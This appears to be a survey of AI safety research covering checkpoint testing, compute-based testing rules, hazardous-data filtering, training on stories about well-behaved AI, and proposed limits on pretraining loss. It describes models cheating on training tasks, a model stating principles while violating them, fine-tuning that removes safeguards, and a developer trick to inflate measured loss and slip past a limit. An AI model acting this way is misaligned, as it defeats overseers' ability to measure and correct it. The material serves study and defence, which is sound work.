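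Small tests are also noisy. GSM-Symbolic had only 50 questions, so each additional right answer raised the score by two points. A score near 50% on that test has a standard error of about seven points, compared with about 1.3 points on the 1,425 MMLU questions. The team warns against drawing conclusions from the difference between two neighboring checkpoints on its shortest tests. This noise matters when testing for dangerous skills, because good questions about them are scarce and expensive to write.

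Tests of checkpoints from the middle of a run may also understate what the model can do, because scores can jump when developers lower the learning rate toward the end. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes several side branches from one run of a model with 8 billion weights. Scores rose quickly in every branch as the learning rate was lowered. ZGCM-1 was trained at a constant learning rate throughout pretraining, so its 54 checkpoints could have had some latent capability of the same kind. A developer can check for this by making a similar branch, which requires some extra training.

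In a second series of tests, which came closer to measuring latent capability, the ZGCM-1 team briefly fine-tuned successive checkpoints on the same data before testing them. Between the end of pretraining and the end of mid-training, the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 36% to 74%. The score on a test of short programs rose from 43% to 74%, and on a test of following instructions from 30% to 73%. Mid-training added only about 14% more tokens. The last checkpoint got three passes through the fine-tuning data and the others got two, so part of the final gain may come from the extra pass.

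The two series differ on MMLU. At the end of pretraining, the base model scored about 60% when tested directly and 44% after the short fine-tuning. The team does not explain the gap. The questions or the answer format may have differed, or the fine-tuning may have lowered the model's score. If a developer's rule were to investigate any model that scores above 50%, the first score would have triggered an investigation and the second would not, even though the weights were nearly the same.

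### Choosing a checkpoint before post-training

Post-training is expensive, so developers want to know which base model will gain most from it, but base scores are an unreliable guide. *No Second Run* reports that rankings of base models often change after fine-tuning, and that a team can raise a model's current scores in ways that lower its later ones, for example by mixing in fine-tuning data too early. The model's developers therefore judged checkpoints by how well they did after a very small fine-tuning, how quickly they learned, and their best score across several ways of testing. By these measures, the model was sometimes still improving when its base scores seemed to have stalled.

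Other results support this. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared six versions of mid-training and found that a strong score right after mid-training did not show which version was the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, found that good pretraining data can have a latent effect that fine-tuning later brings out.

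The choice of checkpoint can go badly wrong. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a programming model with 3 billion weights for between one and almost six passes through the data, then applied GRPO. As the amount of fine-tuning increased, the best pass@10 reached during reinforcement learning fell from 81% to 48%, and checkpoints that scored higher before reinforcement learning tended to score lower after it. Too much fine-tuning had made the model's answers too alike. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, so it learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward.

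By contrast, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that among models of the same size, those with stronger pretraining were always stronger after fine-tuning on puzzles. But those models differed mainly in how long they had trained. When a developer compares different data or training recipes, as in the less encouraging studies, there are more reasons the ranking might change after fine-tuning. *The Magic Correlations* finds that the reliability of such rankings varies widely.

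Yu and colleagues, at NVIDIA, looked for a better test of a base model's potential as a software agent. They took recordings of stronger models solving programming problems and ran each problem's own tests after every change to the code to find the decisive step, the first one after which the tests passed. They then started a base model just before that step and measured how much probability it gave to the successful action, whether it could pick that action out from failed alternatives, and whether it could finish solving the problem itself within 16 attempts.

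They tried this on ten base models whose post-trained versions were already public. The base models' rankings on the three measures closely matched the post-trained versions' rankings on SWE-bench Verified, with rank correlations of 0.96, 0.90 and 0.99. HumanEval, the standard test of writing short programs, had a correlation of −0.39, which is hard to tell from no relationship with only ten models.

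The method could give early warning of an agent's skills while the base model still scores zero on the full task, but it requires a recording of some model succeeding at that task. A company training the most capable model so far may have no such recording for the skills that worry it most.

Forecasts for individual problems have a similar limit. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examines which problems a model will get better at through reinforcement learning. The best predictor was the record of another post-trained version of the same base model, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34 for two base models. The best measure taken from the base model alone had correlations of 0.36 and 0.17, so developers can forecast the effects of post-training better once they have done some of it.

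### Post-training, internal use and release

Once post-training has taught the model to use tools and follow instructions, developers can test it on whole tasks, but it may refuse some of them, and it is still changing. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes scores that moved up and down between nearby checkpoints during reinforcement learning. On a quick test with 19 items, the checkpoints of two runs scored between 14 and 19, and the developers shipped the ones with the highest scores. A model with a steady success rate of 85% would usually score between 14 and 18, so some of these differences may be due to chance. This is a reason to run safety tests on the checkpoint that people will use.

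Even a model's name does not establish which model was tested. OpenAI announced a model called o3 in December 2024 and released an o3 with substantially different scores in April 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, the organizers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, confirmed that the two were different models. The December version had also used about 100 times as much compute on the test. A result therefore applies to a particular set of weights run with a particular amount of compute, and a user who runs the same weights with more compute may get better results.

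The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also guessed that many of OpenAI's products were modified versions of a few base models. If so, a latent skill in one base model could appear in many products. Testing the base model thoroughly would help with all of them, but each version would still need its own tests, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can bring out different skills in each.

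A company can start using a model internally as soon as it is useful, perhaps months before the public gets it. Employees then give it long, messy tasks that no benchmark includes, and logs of this work can reveal skills and failures that the tests missed. By that point the model may have access to the company's code and computers. After release, many more people use the model, and some will try prompts and tools that nobody inside the company thought of. If the company publishes the weights, outsiders can also fine-tune the model, and nobody can withdraw it.

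### When company rules call for tests

The first safety frameworks of three leading companies tied testing to growth in "effective compute" (compute adjusted for improvements in training methods). Anthropic's policy of September 2023 called for tests after every fourfold increase, even during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for them after a twofold increase or a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

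All three companies have since revised their rules. Anthropic's October 2024 version kept the factor of four but allowed six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements to build up between full assessments. OpenAI's April 2025 version tied its tests mainly to deployment, including the use of agents only inside the company if they were a substantial advance in capability.

A trigger based on compute alone can miss large gains in capability, as it would have with ZGCM-1. Under a rule requiring a new test after each fourfold increase in compute, a developer who tested at 1 trillion tokens would not have had to test again until about 4 trillion. Over that interval, the GSM-Symbolic score rose from 26% to 64%. Mid-training then increased the number of tokens by only 14%, far below even OpenAI's original twofold trigger, but the MATH-500 score doubled when measured after a short fine-tuning.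 Counting effective compute would help only if someone had measured how much extra compute the better data was equivalent to. A test at the end of each training stage would have caught the change without that estimate.

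## Changing what a model learns during pretraining

A developer who finds a problem when testing a model can correct it in post-training or change the pretraining text. The argument for changing the text is that post-training only hides what a model has learned, and a little more training brings it back.

This claim has some support. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that attackers have repeatedly undone existing safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Ji and colleagues found that further fine-tuning quickly erases behavior from earlier fine-tuning, while behavior learned in pretraining is far more robust. But the evidence that changes to the pretraining text last is fairly good only for removing factual knowledge, and much weaker for shaping how a model behaves.

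### Filtering out hazardous documents

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model to learn ordinary biology but little that would help someone make a biological weapon. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous topics. A simple program then searched the training documents for these terms and cleared about 92% of the documents for training. The rest could go to a classifier, a small network trained on labeled examples to tell hazardous documents from ordinary biology. Because so few documents reached the classifier, it used less than 1% of the computation spent on training the model.

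They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the program had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in pretraining and 9.4% in mid-training. A milder version used the classifier in mid-training and removed only 5.0% of the documents there. They replaced the removed documents with other text so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

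The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of its questions right, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that never showed the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their general knowledge and common sense showed little or no damage.

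The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about the hazardous topics. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. This is good evidence that the filter kept the knowledge out of the models rather than just hiding it.

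The attack still took only about 0.06% of the computation used to train the model, by the $6ND$ rule. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get than computation, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, against 25% for guessing. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance. Scores on code, prose and general exam questions did not fall significantly. Anthropic describes the model only as medium-sized, does not give the share of data removed,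 and left fine-tuning attacks to future work. The unfiltered model also scored only slightly above chance, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that scores much higher.

The same experiment showed how hard it is to judge a filter without training a model on the data it keeps. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate classifier on artificial test documents. But when the team added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. The team suspects that the artificial documents were too unlike real ones.

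### Filtering single tokens

An otherwise harmless document can contain a hazardous sentence, and deleting the whole document to remove that sentence also loses useful text. Keeping the document is risky because even a few sentences can affect what a model learns. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some French from English pages that occasionally quoted French.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so they tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighboring subject. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the model still receives the medical tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. The stronger version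 also replaces these tokens with a placeholder.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The stronger version made the largest model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. These ratios correspond to much smaller changes in loss. By the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, cutting compute by a factor of 7,000 raises the loss by about 56%, and cutting it by a factor of 30 raises it by about 19%.

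In practice, filtering still greatly reduced the models' medical knowledge. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, while their scores fell slightly in biology and not at all in other sciences. When asked about bone cysts, one model answered that they "are a type of bacteria".

Filtering set the larger models back by proportionally more compute, which is encouraging for its use at scale. But they also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to recover the lost medical knowledge. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, undoing the stronger token filter took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, a method for removing knowledge after training. Undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues had found over other safeguards. Rathi and Radford also warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous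 skill from the few examples the filter misses.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter cutoff can compensate, but it removes more useful text.

The classifier also selects tokens by topic, but a token's topic is only a proxy for whether it teaches the skill. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that estimates each token's influence on a model's performance. In a test on one of O'Brien's filtered models, removing the most influential 10% of tokens from some fine-tuning data raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. A topic classifier would have been a stronger baseline than random deletion.

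### What a filter leaves behind

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even when given the abstract, but no defense withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A model with a search tool could find such text itself, although a person with the same tool often could too.

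Filters also remove useful science. The strictest filter O'Brien's team used deleted about one document in twelve, including harmless ones that contained the listed terms. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict filter did most of its damage to chemistry and biology. Neither team's model was good enough at science to show whether filtering would harm an expert-level research assistant.

Some skills have no separate body of text to delete. Facts about a particular pathogen come from a small set of documents, but a model learns to reason and write code from much of its training text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit a model's offensive hacking ability, which is closely tied to the ability to defend computers. It is also unclear whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless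 text that passed the filter.

Results from language models may not carry over to models of biological sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning may recover harmful capabilities in Evo 2, a genome model whose developers excluded some training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cautions about such fine-tuning experiments that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter.

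Two alternatives to filtering let the model learn from hazardous text but try to contain what it learns. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers what a model learns from flagged text into a set of weights that the developer deletes after training. In a test that removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, this method preserved more of the model's other knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of biology knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes training the model to give hazardous answers only after a special marker, which is absent in normal use. The hazardous knowledge stays in the weights, so this method offers less protection if an attacker obtains them.

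Nearly all these experiments are far below frontier scale. Each of O'Brien's models took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train, while Meta used about 1,700 times as much for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

### Why removing harmful text can backfire

Filtering works less well for making a model refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of the same web text, then gave them all similar safety training. Every model then refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers next fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, and tested them again.

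| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus careful rewrites of riskier text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus explanations of why some content is harmful | 20.0% |

Models trained only on safe text did worse than models trained on everything, perhaps because they had never learned to recognize harmful material. The best mix roughly halved the success rate.

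Maini and colleagues also inserted a warning marker into harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model wrote text, a search procedure dropped continuations likely to lead to the marker, which reduced the success rate to about 8%. When they introduced the marker only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. This is one of the few direct comparisons of one technique at two stages, and it favors pretraining. But marking passages during pretraining also exposed the model to far more marked text, so the advantage may come from the quantity rather than the timing.

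In other tests, however, O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, and that prompts containing several examples of bad behavior could still make them misbehave. They suggest that filters can block a precise fact because few documents contain it. But rudeness and a willingness to help with anything require no special knowledge, so a model can learn them from almost any text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviors.

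Starting earlier is not always better either. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested similar interventions starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of the pretraining tokens. The later starts often gave the most robust models under ordinary text generation. Starting from the beginning worked best when the developer steered the model toward safe text as it wrote.

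### Training on stories about well-behaved AI

Web text includes a lot of fiction and commentary about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether models learn from such text how an AI is expected to behave. They wrote 4,174 questions, each with a choice between a good action and a bad one. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

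For 2,671 of the questions, they had language models write thousands of news articles, research papers and stories about an AI in a similar situation. They held back the other questions to see whether any effect would generalize. They then compared four base models with 6.9 billion weights. Two of these were trained with the added documents, which made up about 1% of their training text. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

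| Training text | Questions used to write the documents | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing discussion of AI, and the effect lasted through post-training. After the same post-training and with the same instruction to behave well, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one, so post-training does not simply preserve what a base model has learned.

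Adding the good examples late in training gave most of the benefit of including them throughout. Models trained on them throughout chose the bad action 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for models given a tenth as many documents in the last 1% of base-model training.

The added documents lowered the average score on seven ordinary tests by 2 to 4 points, but the model trained on them throughout fell from 85% to 74% on a test of easy science questions. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. Picking one of two written options also shows little about what a model would do as an agent, and the training documents described choices closely related to the ones tested.

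### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same documents on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. The researchers added 340 million tokens of good or bad examples after pretraining, then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. They left out the usual safety training so it would not mask the effect.

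On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the models ranked as expected, but the gaps were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly scored about the same, and both did as well as or better than a model trained on neither. On agentic tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misbehavior of any kind may make a model more alert to it. Because the company added the documents only in mid-training, the experiment doesn't show whether including them throughout pretraining would have a longer-lasting effect.

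In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. They invented a job in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained models on documents about AI dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing out work fairly. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples where the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew, so the examples did not show whether the AI was following the charter or minimizing cost. In later tests where the charter's choice was not the cheapest crew, a model with 110 billion weights followed the charter 90% of the time.

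The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though it had trained on 190 million tokens about it. In conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

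The documents had some effect on rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. The model followed these rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on documents about the charter. The job is artificial and the team ran most versions only once, but they saw the same sensitivity to conflicting examples in smaller models.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between what models say and what they do. Models that learn to cheat on their training tasks can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent this by first training models on documents that presented such cheating as acceptable. The models came to describe cheating favorably, but they still became broadly misaligned once they learned to cheat. Telling models in their prompts that cheating was acceptable, while they were learning to cheat, did prevent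 the broader misalignment.

Anthropic has reported better results. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found, according to Baines and colleagues, that training on documents about the principles Anthropic has written for Claude improved its behavior in unfamiliar agentic tasks, and that the effect could last through reinforcement learning. The results may differ because of the documents or the later training. Together, these studies suggest that such documents can influence a model's behavior where later training doesn't determine it, but that even a few contrary examples can override them.

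### What frontier developers disclose

Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers do some basic safety filtering of their pretraining data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at public statements from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. None of the developers gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, by what method, or how they had checked that the filtering worked.

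Developers say even less about using documents to shape behavior. Geodesic Research, the nonprofit behind the experiments by Tice and colleagues, says that frontier labs now use its approach, but it has an interest in appearing influential. OpenAI has published an experiment with the method, which does not show that its products use it. Baines and colleagues had to base their methods on public descriptions, and they expect the leading companies' methods to be more effective.

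## Pretraining loss as a shared measure for limits on AI development

Developers disclose little about what goes into pretraining, but in November 2026 OpenAI published the loss, or average surprise per token, of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki proposed that AI companies use loss to agree on points where they would stop building more capable models until safety research caught up. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own loss curve, along with reasons not to rely on loss alone.

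The proposal addressed the question of how to measure AI companies' speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the companies in September to slow down together, but KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that his call left this question open.

### From compression to common limits

Pachocki starts from the link between prediction and compression that Greene's comparison with gzip illustrated. He writes that modern AI's techniques for different tasks mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a single predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, developers can track the growth of that intelligence with one number.

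Loss also stays useful for longer than most tests. Models soon reach top scores on a benchmark for a particular task, and the scores no longer show which model is better. OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onward, the company has measured perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training.

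KIberblick lists the values together with the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The perplexity column is $e^L$.

| Model | Loss per token | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.2 | Large gains in computer security and mathematics |
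| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki reports that when OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up. In an interview that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Pachocki says this might start with a model that cannot yet run a research program but can suggest enough improvements to pretraining to make loss fall much faster.

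He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring what models do, after which the next limit would apply. One example he gives of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

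On November 30, OpenAI broadened the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. They also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI text provides for outside checks.

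The table gives some support to a limit at a particular loss, because it shows that better predictors came with new abilities. But Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses afterwards, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki says he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that perhaps nobody is testing for it yet.

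Du and colleagues' experiments give some support to the premise, since models of different sizes began to improve on several tests at about the same loss. But those models shared their training text and tokenizer, and the researchers tested them without reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models went through very different post-training, so the table cannot show how much of the new mathematics came from a loss of 0.76 and how much from post-training.

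### The steeper fall in 2026

Cotra, Denain and a colleague at METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model.

The difference matters for a limit because going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one. That is not long for developing a new way to monitor models.

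With so few models, the estimated speed-up depends on how one draws the trend lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from about four to ten times. The earlier line also averages over a 0.08 drop in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a long plateau afterward. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The main exception to the plateau was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

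So the fall in 2026 may partly be catching up. LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that METR should have treated this as the default explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The base model of GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months later, by gw's estimate. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for another big run using computing power that had built up in the meantime.

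Averaging over the whole period makes the change look smaller. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026, loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, an average of about 0.04 a year. That is twice the earlier rate and about a quarter of the later one.

Anthropic's curve fits this reading fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out. If research itself has become faster, for example because AI does more of it, the loss should keep falling quickly. A few months of data are not enough to tell which is happening.

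Either way, Raschka seems right to conclude that pretraining has not stopped improving, if the measurements are sound. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI tests its models on code, and recent models train with more emphasis on code, so they could have become better at predicting code without becoming better predictors in general. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out text.

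Tests on open models provide some evidence against Ord's explanation. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open models on web text, code and a mix of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three measurements correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to his main result. This makes it less likely that code gives a misleading picture, but he could not test OpenAI's base models or its training mix.

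### Correcting for the tokenizer

A change of tokenizer may have produced another artifact. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o used one with about 200,000. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its graph for the change.

A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens for the same text, which raises the loss per token even if the model is equally good. If the new tokenizer split OpenAI's test code into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Unless the losses were corrected for this, the change could hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Tokenization could explain the steep fall in 2026 only if OpenAI later switched to a tokenizer that produces more tokens.

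The remedy is to count surprise per byte of the original text, as Greene did. If a model divides a text of $B$ bytes into $T$ tokens and its loss per token is $L$, then

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{T}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the loss from natural logarithms into bits. Take two invented models and the same 1,000 bytes of text:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
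| Tokens | 250 | 350 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Total surprise (tokens × loss) | 200 | 217 |
| Total in bits | 289 | 313 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.313 |

Model B has a much lower loss per token than model A but needs more bits to store the text, so it is the worse predictor. A limit of 0.70 per token would stop the developer of model B and let the developer of model A continue, even though model A is the better predictor.

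The correction works only if both models are tested on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and one codebase may be more repetitive than the other. Their figures therefore cannot be compared, as both Pachocki and Kaplan acknowledge. The shape of each company's curve is still informative because the company uses the same text throughout.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily put together a shared test text for all the leading companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). The text would have to stay secret or be newly written, because a model that had trained on it would predict it too well. The third party would also need access to base models that companies normally keep to themselves.

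### Gains in ability that loss misses

Even a perfectly comparable loss would measure only the base model. Kaplan's first objection is that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased what models could do while hardly changing their loss.

The Rupture Brief uses Kaplan's figures to compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. If that index has the same scale as the public Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap equals nearly a year of progress among leading models. A limit set just below 0.90 would have allowed both models.

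GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are a more extreme case, with nearly three years of improvement between them but little change in loss. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

Evidence from other companies' models supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI, the research organization behind the index, found that progress on most of its measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering, so it is unclear from the data which of these changes caused the speedup. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions.

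In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply, but Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's capability index shows a break at that point. In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use a long answer, as well as in how well they predict each token. Both indexes let models write as much as they need, so a model can gain points by reasoning better over many tokens while its loss stays the same. OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they relied on each of these two sources of progress. METR presents this as a possible explanation, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

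If the explanation is right, loss and the capability indexes measure overlapping things, and neither can replace the other. The steep fall in loss would also be weaker evidence of faster overall progress than it first appears.

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on loss would leave untouched. He took 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion weights. He corrected their losses for the tokenizer and fitted an equation of the form

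$$\text{index score} \approx a - bL + 6.9\,t$$

where $L$ is the base model's loss, $t$ is the release date of the finished model in years, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. It implies that among models with equally good base models, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of their rate of progress would have remained with loss held fixed. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 75%.

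Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to the leading companies, but he is unsure that it does. Under a limit, companies would put more effort into post-training, which could make progress faster than the historical figure suggests. Progress could also be slower than that figure suggests, because developers of open models can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, while the leading companies have no stronger models to learn from.

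The long-run effect of a limit on loss depends on how much reinforcement learning can add to a base model, which is disputed. If Yue and colleagues are right that the base model bounds what reinforcement learning can achieve, the limit would eventually slow post-training too. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms the best human researchers. Such an AI could probably build smarter ones despite the limit.

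### Making a model look worse than it is

Developers usually have a reason to make their test results look better. A limit on how low loss may go would instead give them a reason to make loss look worse, because a company whose loss appeared to be above the limit could keep training. Kaplan objects that a developer can make loss look worse without making the model any weaker.

Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately crude example. A model that never outputs the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur in the text.

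A less conspicuous trick might work like this. The developer adds an unused token to the vocabulary and trains the model to give it a 10% probability at every position. All the other probabilities shrink to 90% of what they were, so the loss on any real text rises by

$$-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$$

A model with a true loss of 0.70 now has a measured loss of 0.805, so it appears to be well short of a limit at 0.76. The company's software ignores the extra token when the model is in use, so the model works exactly as before.

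An inspector with access to the weights could catch this by looking at the predicted probabilities, or by briefly training the model on ordinary text, which would quickly teach it to stop predicting the unused token. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities a company may have hidden. They expect auditors to notice crude attempts.

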